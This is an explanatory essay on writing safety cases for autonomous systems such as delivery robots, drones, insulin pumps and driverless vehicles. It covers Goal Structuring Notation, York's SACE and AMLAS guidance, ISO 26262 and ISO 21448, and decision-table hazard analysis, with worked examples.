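# Safety cases for how an autonomous system understands its surroundings and decides what to do

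## Safety cases and the four tasks of an autonomous system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Operators of chemical plants and nuclear sites have written such arguments for decades, and developers of autonomous systems now write them too. An autonomous system makes decisions without direct human control, so its safety case has to cover how it understands its surroundings and decides what to do, which used to be the job of a person such as a driver or a nurse.

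A delivery robot in an office corridor can cause harm by misunderstanding its surroundings or by making a bad decision. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot that is following a planned path when an object lies ahead. The robot can continue at the same speed, continue more slowly, steer round the object, or stop and wait. Suppose it continues at the same speed and hits the object. Its sensors may have missed the object. In that case its belief state, meaning what the system takes to be true of its surroundings at that moment, showed an empty corridor, and continuing was the right decision given that belief. Or the robot may have detected the object and continued anyway. The two collisions would look the same to a bystander, but an engineer has to distinguish them because a better camera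 would help only in the first case.

### Claims, evidence and context

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a safety case into a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. The claim states the property the author wants to establish. The evidence includes items such as test results, analyses and inspection records. Each step of the argument justifies one claim using evidence, smaller claims or both, and the smaller claims need their own justification. The author must also state the context, which is the set of conditions under which a claim is supposed to hold.

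An invented example makes this less abstract. A warehouse fits a speed limiter to a motorised cart, and the top claim is that the limiter keeps the cart below 6 km/h. The context is a level indoor floor. Underneath sit three smaller claims:

- The wheel sensor reads the speed to within 0.2 km/h. Calibration records support this.
- The limiter cuts the motor within a tenth of a second of a reading of 5.5 km/h. Timing tests support this.
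- The cart can gain no more than 0.2 km/h in a tenth of a second. Trials with an empty cart, which accelerates hardest, support this.

The cart's true speed is then at most 5.7 km/h when the sensor reads 5.5, and at most 5.9 km/h when the motor cuts out. This argument depends on its context. On a ramp it fails, even though all its evidence is still true, because a cart can keep gaining speed downhill with its motor off.

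The addition in this argument is as good as a proof. The steps from evidence to claim are weaker, because a year of calibration records gives good reason to trust the sensor tomorrow but doesn't guarantee that it will work. Rushby calls such steps inductive, in contrast to deductive steps, whose conclusions must be true if their premises are. He thinks some weakness of this sort is unavoidable, because anyone arguing for safety has to think of all the circumstances a system will meet and everything that could go wrong, with only finite resources to explore what may be an infinite space. That space is small for a cart on a level floor but large for a robot among office workers and visitors.

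### Drawing the argument

The cart's argument fits in a few lines. Real safety arguments are far longer, and many engineers draw them as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the current definition. It is the third version, and users of the notation issued the first in 2011. GSN has few main elements.

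| Element | Shape | What it holds | In the cart's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The limiter keeps the cart below 6 km/h |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way smaller goals add up to a larger one | Add the sensor error to the speed gained before the motor cuts out |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The calibration records |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The conditions or definitions behind a goal | Level indoor floor |

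A goal must be a statement that a reader can judge true or false, as the software firm Adelard explains in its introduction to the notation. For example, "The sensor reads the speed to within 0.2 km/h" can be a goal, but "Sensor calibration" can't because it is only a topic.

Adelard developed a rival notation, Claims-Argument-Evidence, which differs from GSN mostly in emphasis. Its users explain at length why each step holds, while GSN users rely more on the diagram's structure. Rushby objects that parts of both notations, such as context, have no precise meaning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, which hosts the GSN working group, allows a context element either to describe a condition in words or to refer to an engineering document. For the cart, "level indoor floor" might be a plain description or a reference to a site survey that records a loading ramp, so two reviewers could approve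 the same diagram while assuming different warehouse conditions.

A diagram of goals and solutions can also leave doubt about whether the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. Each scenario is a combination of task, state of the environment and decision that could lead to harm. Even if a safety case shows that a robot copes with every scenario listed, the robot may still be unsafe in one that was left out. GSN addresses this with the assurance claim point, a small black square on the diagram that marks where the safety case needs a further argument about how much confidence an artefact deserves. An artefact is any product of the safety work, such as the list of scenarios or the description of the operating domain (the stated conditions within which the system is meant to work autonomously).

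Rushby had described claim points by 2015, and the working group added them to the standard in 2021. They matter more for autonomous systems than for carts. Many of the argument templates from Hawkins and colleagues are for filling in claim points, because, they say, managing uncertainty is important when a system is autonomous.

### Sense, understand, decide, act

Anyone writing a safety case needs some model of what the system does, so that they can say which part of it a claim is about. The York researchers use a cycle of four tasks, which *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) sets out as follows.

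1. The system senses its environment and produces measurements. A barometer, for example, measures atmospheric pressure.
2. It understands the environment by working out something more abstract from those measurements. From pressure it can derive altitude, after correcting for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure.
3. It decides on a course of action that serves its purpose.
4. It acts, which may mean moving, picking up an object or switching on a light.

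McDermid and colleagues call the measurements and the derived properties together a world model. The belief state is the content of that model at a given moment. When the system acts, it changes its surroundings, senses the change, and starts the cycle again. A fruit-picking robot repeats this cycle until it has picked all the ripe raspberries. McDermid and colleagues regard York's model of this cycle as broadly equivalent to older ones such as observe, orient, decide, act.

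A drone with a barometer can fail at one of the four tasks while performing the other three correctly. For example, the drone might fly into an area of low pressure with software that fails to correct for it. The barometer reads the pressure accurately, but the software converts that reading into an altitude higher than the true one. The drone is set to hold a fixed height, so it descends, which is the correct choice for an aircraft that is too high. The motors respond as they should. The drone sinks towards the ground solely because of the error in understanding its altitude.

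The tasks are functions and need not correspond to separate parts of the design. Engineers can use conventional software, learned components (parts whose behaviour comes from training, either on data or by trial and error) or a mixture for sensing and understanding, and likewise for deciding and acting.

### Where understanding stops and deciding begins

Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that understanding and deciding can be hard to separate, and they give two examples of the difference. A mobile robot detects a static object (understanding) and then chooses whether to slow down or change course (deciding). An autonomous medical device classifies a patient's vital signs (understanding) and then chooses whether to increase the medication (deciding). They add that choosing not to increase it can cause harm by delaying treatment, so a decision to do nothing also needs an argument.

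These examples suggest a working test, which is whether the system has chosen one of its own options yet. A robot's forecast that the person ahead is about to step sideways belongs to understanding, because the robot hasn't chosen anything yet. The test also exposes decisions hidden in classifications. Suppose the medical device's engineers define "abnormal" as "readings that call for a higher dose", and the device raises the dose whenever it classifies readings as abnormal. The classifier is then choosing the treatment, although its stated task is to describe the patient. A reviewer who checked only the classifier's accuracy would miss this.

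McDermid and colleagues offer another way to separate understanding from deciding. They analyse understanding by looking for errors in the world model that could lead to hazardous decisions, and deciding by looking for decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect. If the robot in the corridor would still drive into the object with a perfect world model, better sensors would not prevent the collision.

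The safety argument gives decisions more weight than understanding. Hawkins and colleagues treat a wrong understanding as a possible cause of harm, but hold that the decision ultimately determines whether the outcome is safe. If a robot wrongly registers an object behind it but would have driven forward anyway, the error causes no harm. This is why York's process for finding hazardous scenarios starts from decisions, and why nobody can say how good the understanding must be without first knowing which decisions depend on it.

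### Where the subject came from

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the safety case to British rules on major accident hazards in the chemical industry, which it dates to 1989. Those rules required a site to produce a written report arguing that it had dealt with its hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) names aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry among the later users. From defence and rail, the UK Ministry of Defence and the consultancy LR Rail contributed to the standard for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents safety arguments as diagrams. The ministry's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends such diagrams for explaining how evidence supports a claim that a system is tolerably safe.

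Rail also had autonomous systems early. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London, whose driverless trains have a good safety record. Unlike cars on public roads, these trains have barriers that keep people off the tracks and a signalling system that controls the traffic, so they have little to interpret or decide.

The turning point for road vehicles was UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020. It defines a safety case almost exactly as York does, gives developers a long list of points to consider, and leaves the choice of technology to them. Wagner and Carlan write that safety cases have since become best practice for autonomous vehicles. They are insiders, because their company, Edge Case Research, has helped to write such standards and advises vehicle developers. Still, the practice has spread beyond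 voluntary standards, and manufacturers face a similar requirement under UN rules on automated driving.

The University of York and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation launched a research programme on the safety of robots and autonomous systems in July 2018, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which the same partners opened in April 2024. The Centre's *Foundational research pillars* describes its strands of research. For understanding, its researchers study how sensors and learning algorithms fail, and they are adapting the hazard and operability study, an established industrial method, to find such failures in advance. For decision-making, they are developing ways to analyse an autonomous system's choices and to construct controllers that are correct by design even though a neural network supplies their information about their surroundings.

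The University of York published AMLAS, its guidance on learned components, in February 2021 and SACE, which covers the whole system, in July 2022. A revision of SACE in July 2026 mainly changed the verification stage. York presents the BIG Argument, published in March 2025, as a way of joining SACE and AMLAS to a wider case that also covers ethics. McDermid and colleagues had earlier described two further processes to bridge the gap between SACE and AMLAS: SAUS, for the safety assurance of understanding, and SADA, for the safety assurance of decision-making. York has published research papers on both, and SACE now contains a procedure for analysing decisions, but neither process has its own guide.

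A developer can therefore follow a full York procedure for the whole vehicle, and another for a neural network inside it. For the step between them, where the vehicle uses the network's output to build a picture of the road and then chooses what to do, the developer has to assemble an argument from research papers and other people's standards. Even the published guides leave questions open. McDermid and colleagues concede that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs, and Hawkins and colleagues expect the developer to supply the definition of "sufficiently safe".

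## How the argument differs from one for conventional control software

Conventional control software, such as the program behind a car's anti-lock brakes, follows rules that engineers wrote before the product left the factory. The safety argument for such software is well established. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly reduce it to four principles and a fifth that applies to all of them, which they call "4+1". They drew the principles from good practice and standards for aircraft, cars, railways and industrial equipment.

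### The conventional argument

1. Engineers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident.
2. The requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down into a detailed design.
3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Engineers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not anticipate.

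The "+1" is that the confidence behind each of these claims should be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

Infusion pumps, which deliver fluid or medicine to a patient at a set rate, show why the requirements have to be specific. The US Food and Drug Administration received reports of pumps whose software read a single keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 mL an hour could deliver 100. A general requirement that the software be correct would not help engineers find this problem. They therefore start from the hazard, in this case an overdose, work back to the software failures that could cause it, and write a requirement to prevent each one.

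Software can meet its specification without fulfilling the intent of a safety requirement. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its safety requirements included that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, must not deploy in the air. The detailed design defined "on the ground" as a weight of over 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to the right, with its weight on one landing gear, and the wheel on the ground slid over the water without reaching that speed. Neither condition was met, so the software followed its specification and did not deploy the spoilers or the reversers, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft left the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

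Most evidence in a conventional safety case concerns whether the software meets its requirements. Engineers review the design and the code, run static analysis (which examines code without running it), test the program, and measure how much of the code the tests covered. Sometimes they also prove mathematically that the program's logic meets its specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, ranging from coding guidelines to tests of the finished software.

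Software that satisfies its requirements can still do something dangerous that they don't specify. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. When the backup failed too, the software went back to using the first accelerometer, because after a restart it no longer treated that sensor as faulty. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and returned to Perth safely.

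The amount of evidence needed depends on what else could prevent an accident if the software fails. Nothing could take over from the primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 if it failed, so its developers needed the highest level of assurance, including mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one, so the software needs less evidence. Many standards express this as integrity levels. ISO 26262 has four, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, and the level determines how strongly the standard recommends each method.

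*Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) turns the principles into a template in Goal Structuring Notation. The template starts with one goal for each way the software could contribute to a hazard. For example, an aircraft might display the wrong altitude because the software supplied a wrong value or none at all. Under each goal, the engineer argues at every level of design that the requirements have kept their intent and that the design has added no new hazards. At any level, the engineer can also provide evidence that the software meets its requirements. A separate argument covers confidence.

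### What autonomy changes

The principles still make sense for an autonomous system, but each is harder to meet.

| Principle | Conventional control software | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requirements | Engineers fix the responses in advance, and a person handles surprises | The system chooses its own response, in surroundings that nobody can fully specify |
| Intent preserved | Engineers can usually translate the intent into measurable conditions | Important terms such as "pedestrian" have no complete definition |
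| Requirements satisfied | Engineers compare readable code with a specification | The specification may be incomplete and the component unreadable |
| Hazardous behaviour mitigated | Engineers look mainly for faults and side effects of the design | Engineers must also look for harm from parts that work as designed |
| Confidence in proportion to risk | The integrity level determines which methods to use | The same methods leave more doubt about how the system will behave |

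A conventional program makes decisions by applying rules that a person coded in advance. An autonomous system works out the best action from its own understanding of its surroundings, as Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) explain in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*. Its engineers cannot list and check every response, and they often cannot fully specify the surroundings either. For example, a robot in an office will encounter wet floors, blind corners and objects left in corridors.

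Many conventional systems also work in complicated surroundings, but they have a person to deal with the unexpected. The pilot of the Boeing 777 disengaged the autopilot, though the pilots at Warsaw had no override. Safety engineers have mostly treated such a person's decisions as a human factors issue and tried to improve them through training, procedures and supervision. Osborne and colleagues argue that without the person, safe decision-making becomes a purely technical issue. The requirements then have to cover situations that a driver or nurse would have handled with common sense.

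### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They give three causes:

- The surroundings are complex and unpredictable.
- The system itself is complex and unpredictable.
- People are handing over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and ethical judgement.

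Every complex system has some gap of this kind, as Burton and colleagues acknowledge. At Warsaw, the gap was between being "on the ground" and the weight and wheel-speed thresholds used to detect it. After the accident, an engineer could at least identify what the thresholds failed to cover and change them. A definition of "pedestrian" is harder to correct, because people learn such categories partly from examples and no list of rules captures them completely. For example, a rule that defines a pedestrian as an upright figure on two legs would leave out a wheelchair user and a child crawling after a ball.

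Developers still have to give the component some measurable requirement. York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example that turns the task of identifying a pedestrian into a rule about the box that the software draws around each person in the image. The box may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This rule is easy to test, but a component that misses a pedestrian does not break it, because it draws no box. The developer needs another requirement for missed pedestrians, and perhaps more for cases that neither requirement covers.

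In medicine, too, a system's specification can fall short of its intention. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, which advises doctors on treating sepsis with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. The system uses 48 recorded variables to place a patient in one of 750 states. The intention is to cure the patient, but the specification is to choose treatments that will probably move the patient towards higher-scoring states. The electronic record omits some of what a doctor notices at the bedside, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

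Developers can narrow the gap by restricting what the system does. For example, they can limit an automated car to certain stretches of motorway in good weather, with no overtaking, or leave the final decision on treatment to a doctor. Burton and colleagues point out that each restriction makes the system less useful. The doctor may also be a weak safeguard, since busy clinicians can come to rely on the advice without questioning it.

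*Safe AI* (2022) links the gap between intention and specification to poor acceptance criteria, the conditions that evidence must meet before deployment, and to doubt about whether the claims in a safety case reflect how safe the system really is. If the criteria come from a specification that omits part of what was intended, a system can meet all of them and still be unsafe.

### Checking a system without a complete specification

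Salay and Czarnecki measured how much conventional evidence still applies after these changes. They took the verification and testing methods in an earlier edition of ISO 26262, weighted each by how strongly the standard recommended it, and calculated what share engineers could still use. If the component had no specification, about half of the methods of each kind remained usable. If it had a specification but people could not interpret its inner workings, as with a neural network, 97% of the testing methods remained usable but only 26% of the verification methods, which include code inspections and walkthroughs. These figures treat the two problems separately, but a neural network that detects pedestrians has both.

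Burton and colleagues argue that training a component on examples only moves the problem of the missing definition, because engineers then have to show that what the component learned matches what they meant. They describe a network that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign, and there is no written rule that would explain the change.

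Autonomous systems can also cause harm when no component has failed. Osborne and colleagues mention an office robot that does not detect a transparent door. Its sensor may be working as designed, and its code may contain no errors. Conventional systems can have this kind of accident too, as at Warsaw, where nothing on the aircraft had broken. But a robot that has to interpret an office can go wrong in many more situations than software that has to tell whether an aircraft has landed.

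Integrity levels are less useful here too. They rest on the idea that more rigorous development makes software failures rarer, which is harder to rely on when a component learns from data. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) puts the error rate of such components on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. At one error in a thousand, a component that classifies ten images a second makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average. Most of these mistakes may be harmless, but engineers can't use the integrity level to identify the dangerous ones.

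### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

The car industry divides the problem between two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction. It excludes their nominal performance, which is how well they work when nothing is broken. Engineers who apply it assume that the intended function is safe.

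ISO 21448 deals with cases where that assumption fails. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are either insufficiencies of specification, such as an incomplete rule for the distance a car's cruise control should keep from the vehicle ahead, or performance insufficiencies, which are technical limits such as a sensor's range. Either kind can lie dormant until a specific feature of the situation, called a triggering condition, activates it.

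Suppose a car on a motorway brakes hard for no good reason. The hazard falls under ISO 26262 if a broken circuit sent a false signal to the brakes, and under ISO 21448 if the emergency braking system mistook a road sign for a vehicle. Replacing a part would fix the broken circuit, but for the road sign, engineers have to find out what made it look like a vehicle and then change the system or restrict where it operates.

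ISO 21448 defines intended functionality as "specified functionality", which can hide the semantic gap, the difference between the two that concerns Burton and colleagues. The standard still covers gaps in a specification as insufficiencies, but only when they contribute to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. A note adds that behaviour can match the specification without matching what the driver expects.

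Burton and colleagues complained in 2019 that SOTIF work focused on driver assistance, but the 2022 edition of the SOTIF standard covers every level of driving automation. ISO 26262 is under revision. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a ballot on a draft of the part on supporting processes, and the draft's scope still excludes nominal performance. A third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both malfunction and insufficient performance in learned components. In March 2026, ISO registered a preliminary project for a full series of standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

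Developers use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 together. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), by MISRA, a consortium that writes guidelines for safety-related electronics, lists both standards among the measures that support one claim about the whole vehicle. MISRA's 2019 guidelines on safety arguments covered only ISO 26262. MISRA says that fully automated vehicles need further work.

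### Supplement or replace

The conventional argument can still work for a system without a driver. Osborne and colleagues accept that automated passenger railways can reasonably rely on classical safety engineering, because their surroundings are controlled. Engineers can list most of what a train will meet on a line such as the Docklands Light Railway, but they cannot make such a list for a driverless car on a city street.

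Much of an autonomous system is conventional. The software that turns a robot's wheels at a chosen speed has a clear specification, and engineers can review and test it in the usual way. ISO likewise does not intend ISO 21448 for functions such as airbags and stability control, which already have trusted safety methods.

McDermid and colleagues therefore argue that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems. Engineers should still look for single points of failure, for example, and remove them or reduce their effects. They also need extra methods to address how the system understands its surroundings and decides what to do. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) takes the same approach in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V3*, which deliberately concentrates on what autonomy adds and leaves out general safety engineering.

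Other researchers see a larger difference. Burton and colleagues write that autonomous systems "disrupt" established practices of design and safety assurance. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, argue that developers of automated vehicles can no longer just collect the evidence that each stage of development produces. Gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete tests, so a vehicle could pass every planned test even though its developers never considered the situation that causes a crash. Loba and colleagues want developers to argue explicitly that the remaining risk is reasonable and that the argument's assumptions still hold once the vehicles are in use.

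The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Habli and McDermid co-wrote both *Mind the Gaps* and *The Safety of Autonomy*, and McDermid and colleagues concede that the long-established model of how faults lead to failures needs reconsidering. The 4+1 principles all still hold without a human driver. The critics' evidence counts against particular methods, such as code inspection and tables of measures for each integrity level, and mainly where a system interprets its surroundings or chooses an action. Those two tasks require so many additions to the conventional argument that the result is effectively a new one, though it can still be part of a conventional safety case.

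For some systems, adding to the conventional argument may not be enough. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps* advises against giving safety-related tasks in open surroundings to systems that can adapt their own goals, because nobody could be sure that the new goals would be appropriate.

### The argument in five premises

McDermid and colleagues analyse understanding and deciding separately, and add stages for failures, operation outside the intended domain, and verification. This division suggests an argument with five premises. If all five hold, the system understands its surroundings and chooses its actions safely enough for its stated use. The conventional argument still covers faults in motors, wiring and ordinary code, and the confidence in each premise should still match the risk. An office robot that may encounter a closed glass door can illustrate the five premises.

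1. The developer has found the harmful decisions and specified safe behaviour. Driving on towards the closed door is a harmful decision, and the specification requires the robot to stop short of it.
2. The picture of the world is good enough. The robot detects closed glass doors early enough to stop.
3. The chosen action is safe if the picture is right. When the robot has detected the door it does stop, and it does not swerve into a person standing nearby.
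4. The system stays safe when the picture is wrong or when it leaves its operating domain. If the robot misses the door, it is moving too slowly to break the glass and a switch in its bumper cuts the motors. If it rolls out into the car park, it stops and calls for help.
5. Tests and operation bear out the other four premises. The robot has passed trials with every type of glass door in the building, and records from daily use reveal no hazardous situation that the developer had overlooked.

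## Finding the decisions that could cause harm

The first of the five premises is that the developer has found which decisions could cause harm and specified safe behaviour. The first three stages of York's SACE guidance cover this work. The developer describes where the system will operate, works out which of its decisions could hurt someone there, and writes down how it must behave instead.

### Describing the operating domain

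Developers begin by stating what the system does on its own. An office delivery robot might drive between rooms by itself but rely on a person to load its packages, so developers don't need to analyse how it would lift a box. They then describe the operating domain and the operating scenarios, which are sequences of events inside that domain. In one scenario from Hawkins and colleagues, the robot and a person approach the same corner of a corridor from opposite directions.

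The hard part is choosing how much detail to include. If the description of an office lists only "doors", it omits whether any are glass, which lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to record the doors' material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they would list children and adults separately. They also want the description to include people and things that have no part in the task, such as visitors to a building whom a delivery robot could run into.

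Every added detail makes the later analysis longer. If each condition can be true or false, and the system can be right or wrong about it, one condition gives four combinations of truth and belief, two give 16, and five give 1,024. These counts don't yet include what the system might do. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to go back and forth, adding or removing detail as they learn in the later stages what matters.

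### Decision Safety Analysis

In stage 2, the developer breaks each scenario into steps, from the event that triggers it to the point where the system has succeeded. Some steps are understanding points, where the system needs a fact about its surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues phrase these as yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is an obstacle in the robot's planned path. Other steps are decision points, where the system has to choose.

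The rest of the stage closely follows Decision Safety Analysis, a method from Osborne and colleagues, who also helped to write SACE. It has five steps:

1. Identify the features of the environment that bear on the decision. For a shuttle about to enter a British roundabout, a cyclist to its right matters, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind it does not.
2. Find the decision points and list the options at each. The options can involve only what the system controls, which for a vehicle means its speed and direction.
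3. Combine each option with the true state of the world and with the system's belief about it.
4. Work out the outcome of each combination, and write up the harmful ones as hazardous scenarios.
5. Define mitigations. These can be design changes, such as an extra sensor, or safety requirements on the system or on the building around it.

### The robot and the object

In the delivery robot example, the robot is following its planned path, and there may be an object ahead. Two possible states of the path, two possible beliefs about it and four options make 16 combinations.

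| Option | Object there, robot knows | Object there, robot unaware | Path clear, robot believes there is an object | Path clear, robot knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at same speed | Collision | Collision | Safe by luck | Safe |
| Continue more slowly | Less severe collision | Less severe collision | Safe by luck | Safe but slow |
| Change path to avoid object | Safe | Not possible | Needless detour | Not possible |
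| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction, sudden stop | Possible obstruction |

Hawkins and colleagues give nine of these outcomes, eight for an object that is really there and one for a robot that correctly continues at full speed along a clear path. The other seven follow from the same reasoning.

The four collisions are the obvious hazards, but how bad they are depends on details that aren't in the table. Hawkins and colleagues note that the robot might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and that it could hit harder than expected on a wet floor because its wheels slip when it brakes.

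An outcome is "safe by luck" when a robot believes there is an object ahead but drives on, and the path happens to be clear. The same choice would cause a collision if the object were real. In a similar table for blind corners, Osborne and colleagues rate such outcomes as safe but attribute them to a bug in the robot's path planning, and they still write a requirement to address them.

Stopping can cause harm in every column, even though it seems cautious. A stationary robot can block a corridor that people need. A needless stop can be worse because nobody expects it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that is about to enter a roundabout, wrongly believes a cyclist is there, and stops. The driver behind may run into it. They consider this less severe than hitting a cyclist. Even so, a developer can't make the car safe simply by having it treat every doubtful shape as a cyclist,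 because that would prevent some collisions with cyclists but cause more collisions from behind.

### Why the belief is left out of the hazardous scenario

A hazardous scenario combines a task, a state of the environment and a decision. In the worst case in the table, the robot is following a planned path, a static object is in the path, and the robot maintains its speed and direction. Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's belief out of the scenario because belief states are "merely hypothesised causes of a failure".

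This combines two entries in the table into one scenario, and the developer has to prevent both. If the scenario specified an unaware robot, a developer could fit a better camera and stop there. The list of scenarios would also grow with every new reason for a wrong belief, such as a dirty lens or a glass door. Engineers still need those reasons when they design the robot's parts, and a later stage of SACE has guidewords for finding perception failures.

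### Writing the safe operating concept

In stage 3, the developer turns the hazardous scenarios into safety requirements for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues recommend sentence templates to keep these unambiguous, such as "When [trigger], the [system] shall [response]". For the scenario above, a requirement could read: "When a static object is on its planned path, the robot shall stop or change course before it comes within 0.3 metres of the object." The 0.3 metres is an invented figure, but a real requirement would also need to specify a distance.

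This requirement rules out all four collisions in the table, whatever the robot believes. It describes only behaviour that a bystander could observe. Engineers can then work out what each part, such as the cameras and brakes, must do to meet it. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to respond, and slows by 1 metre per second every second. It covers half a metre before it starts to brake and another half metre while braking, so it has to detect the object at least 1.3 metres away. If a wet floor halves its braking, that distance becomes 1.8 metres. Preventing needless stops requires a separate requirement.

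The requirements are part of the safe operating concept. Where necessary, the developer adds reduced operating domains, which restrict the system further under certain conditions. For example, a shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed.

The concept also has to define "sufficiently safe", which SACE leaves open because the definition depends on law, ethics and how much risk people will tolerate. Without this definition, the developer cannot finish the analysis. The table shows that slowing down makes a collision less severe, but the acceptance criteria for deployment have to establish whether a less severe collision is acceptable.

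Before moving on, the developer checks that the concept deals with every hazardous scenario on the list. Hawkins and colleagues want people who develop and operate the system to give an independent view, and suggest showing them simulations of how it would behave.

### When doing nothing causes harm

An autonomous insulin pump monitors a patient's blood sugar and can increase, decrease, maintain or stop the insulin infusion. In one scenario from Hawkins and colleagues, the patient's blood sugar rises and the pump detects the rise correctly but maintains the current rate. The patient's blood sugar could then reach an unsafe level.

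A robot in a corridor can usually stop without hurting anyone, but an insulin pump has no option that is safe in most situations. Reducing insulin harms a patient whose blood sugar is rising, increasing it harms one whose blood sugar is already low, and keeping the rate unchanged can be wrong in either case.

This makes it hard to choose a reduced operating domain for the pump. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that if the pump loses its connection to the hospital's patient records, it might be barred from changing the infusion rate until the connection returns or a health professional steps in. But in their other example, keeping the rate unchanged harms the patient. The restriction is safe only if someone responds quickly, and another of their sample requirements is that the pump's alarms must not distract intensive-care nurses unnecessarily. A developer would have to analyse the restricted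 pump with the same decision table before relying on it.

### Why Osborne and colleagues rejected an exhaustive analysis

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts look for hazards by combining each part of a process with guidewords such as "no", "more" or "late" and asking what would happen. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, applies the guidewords to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software design. One example is a robotic walking aid that helps elderly patients stand up. The robot must be in front of the patient before the operation starts. Applying "no" to this condition leads analysts to consider a patient who tries to stand while the robot is out of position and may fall.

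Osborne and colleagues object to using this method for decisions because Guiochet's diagrams do not make the decisions explicit or give the analysis clear start and end points. They also object that the method is exhaustive but unfocused, so analysts can spend much effort on deviations that hardly matter. Osborne and colleagues instead draw activity diagrams, a kind of flowchart, and mark the decision points and options on them. They still use HAZOP guidewords, but only at the points that could contribute to a harmful decision, after the decision table has removed the safe outcomes.

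They tried this on robots that deliver packages in a three-storey university building, where a building management system controls the doors and the lift. The analysis produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building system. At blind corners, the robots must slow to 0.25 metres per second and the building system must enforce that speed. The building system can do this only at permanent corners. A bag left against a desk can create a temporary one, so the robots must also recognise when something is blocking their usual view.

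Osborne and colleagues then carried out a full HAZOP on the same system. The analysis ran to 834 lines and took a long time, but produced no further requirements for the robots.

This is good evidence that their method saves work, but weaker evidence that it finds every decision that could cause harm. Both analyses used the same activity diagrams, so a decision missing from the diagrams would have been missing from both. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a complete description of the operating domain. They have applied it to only one robot system, in a building they could control, and do not yet claim that it works elsewhere.

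The saving may also matter less than they suggest. Guiochet reports that analysts considered roughly 1,000 to 2,500 deviations in each of three robot projects, and that each study took less than half a person-month. He saw no combinatorial explosion. A developer who can spare two weeks could do both analyses. The better reason to use Decision Safety Analysis is that it deals directly with decisions and the environment. Guiochet concedes that his diagrams leave out conditions such as lighting, which can change a deviation's effects.

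### The completeness objection

A decision table can only cover scenarios that somebody has thought of. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no list for an urban street can be complete, and they want as few unidentified scenarios as possible. Yet the top claim in their argument template for stage 2 is that "all hazardous scenarios" are identified. Their explanation softens this to "sufficiently identified", which is the most that a developer of a street vehicle could support. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) run into the same problem in *SCALOFT*, a York project on testing a drone in a mine. They call the space of possible situations limitless and say that their approach gives no clear answer to "how much is enough?"

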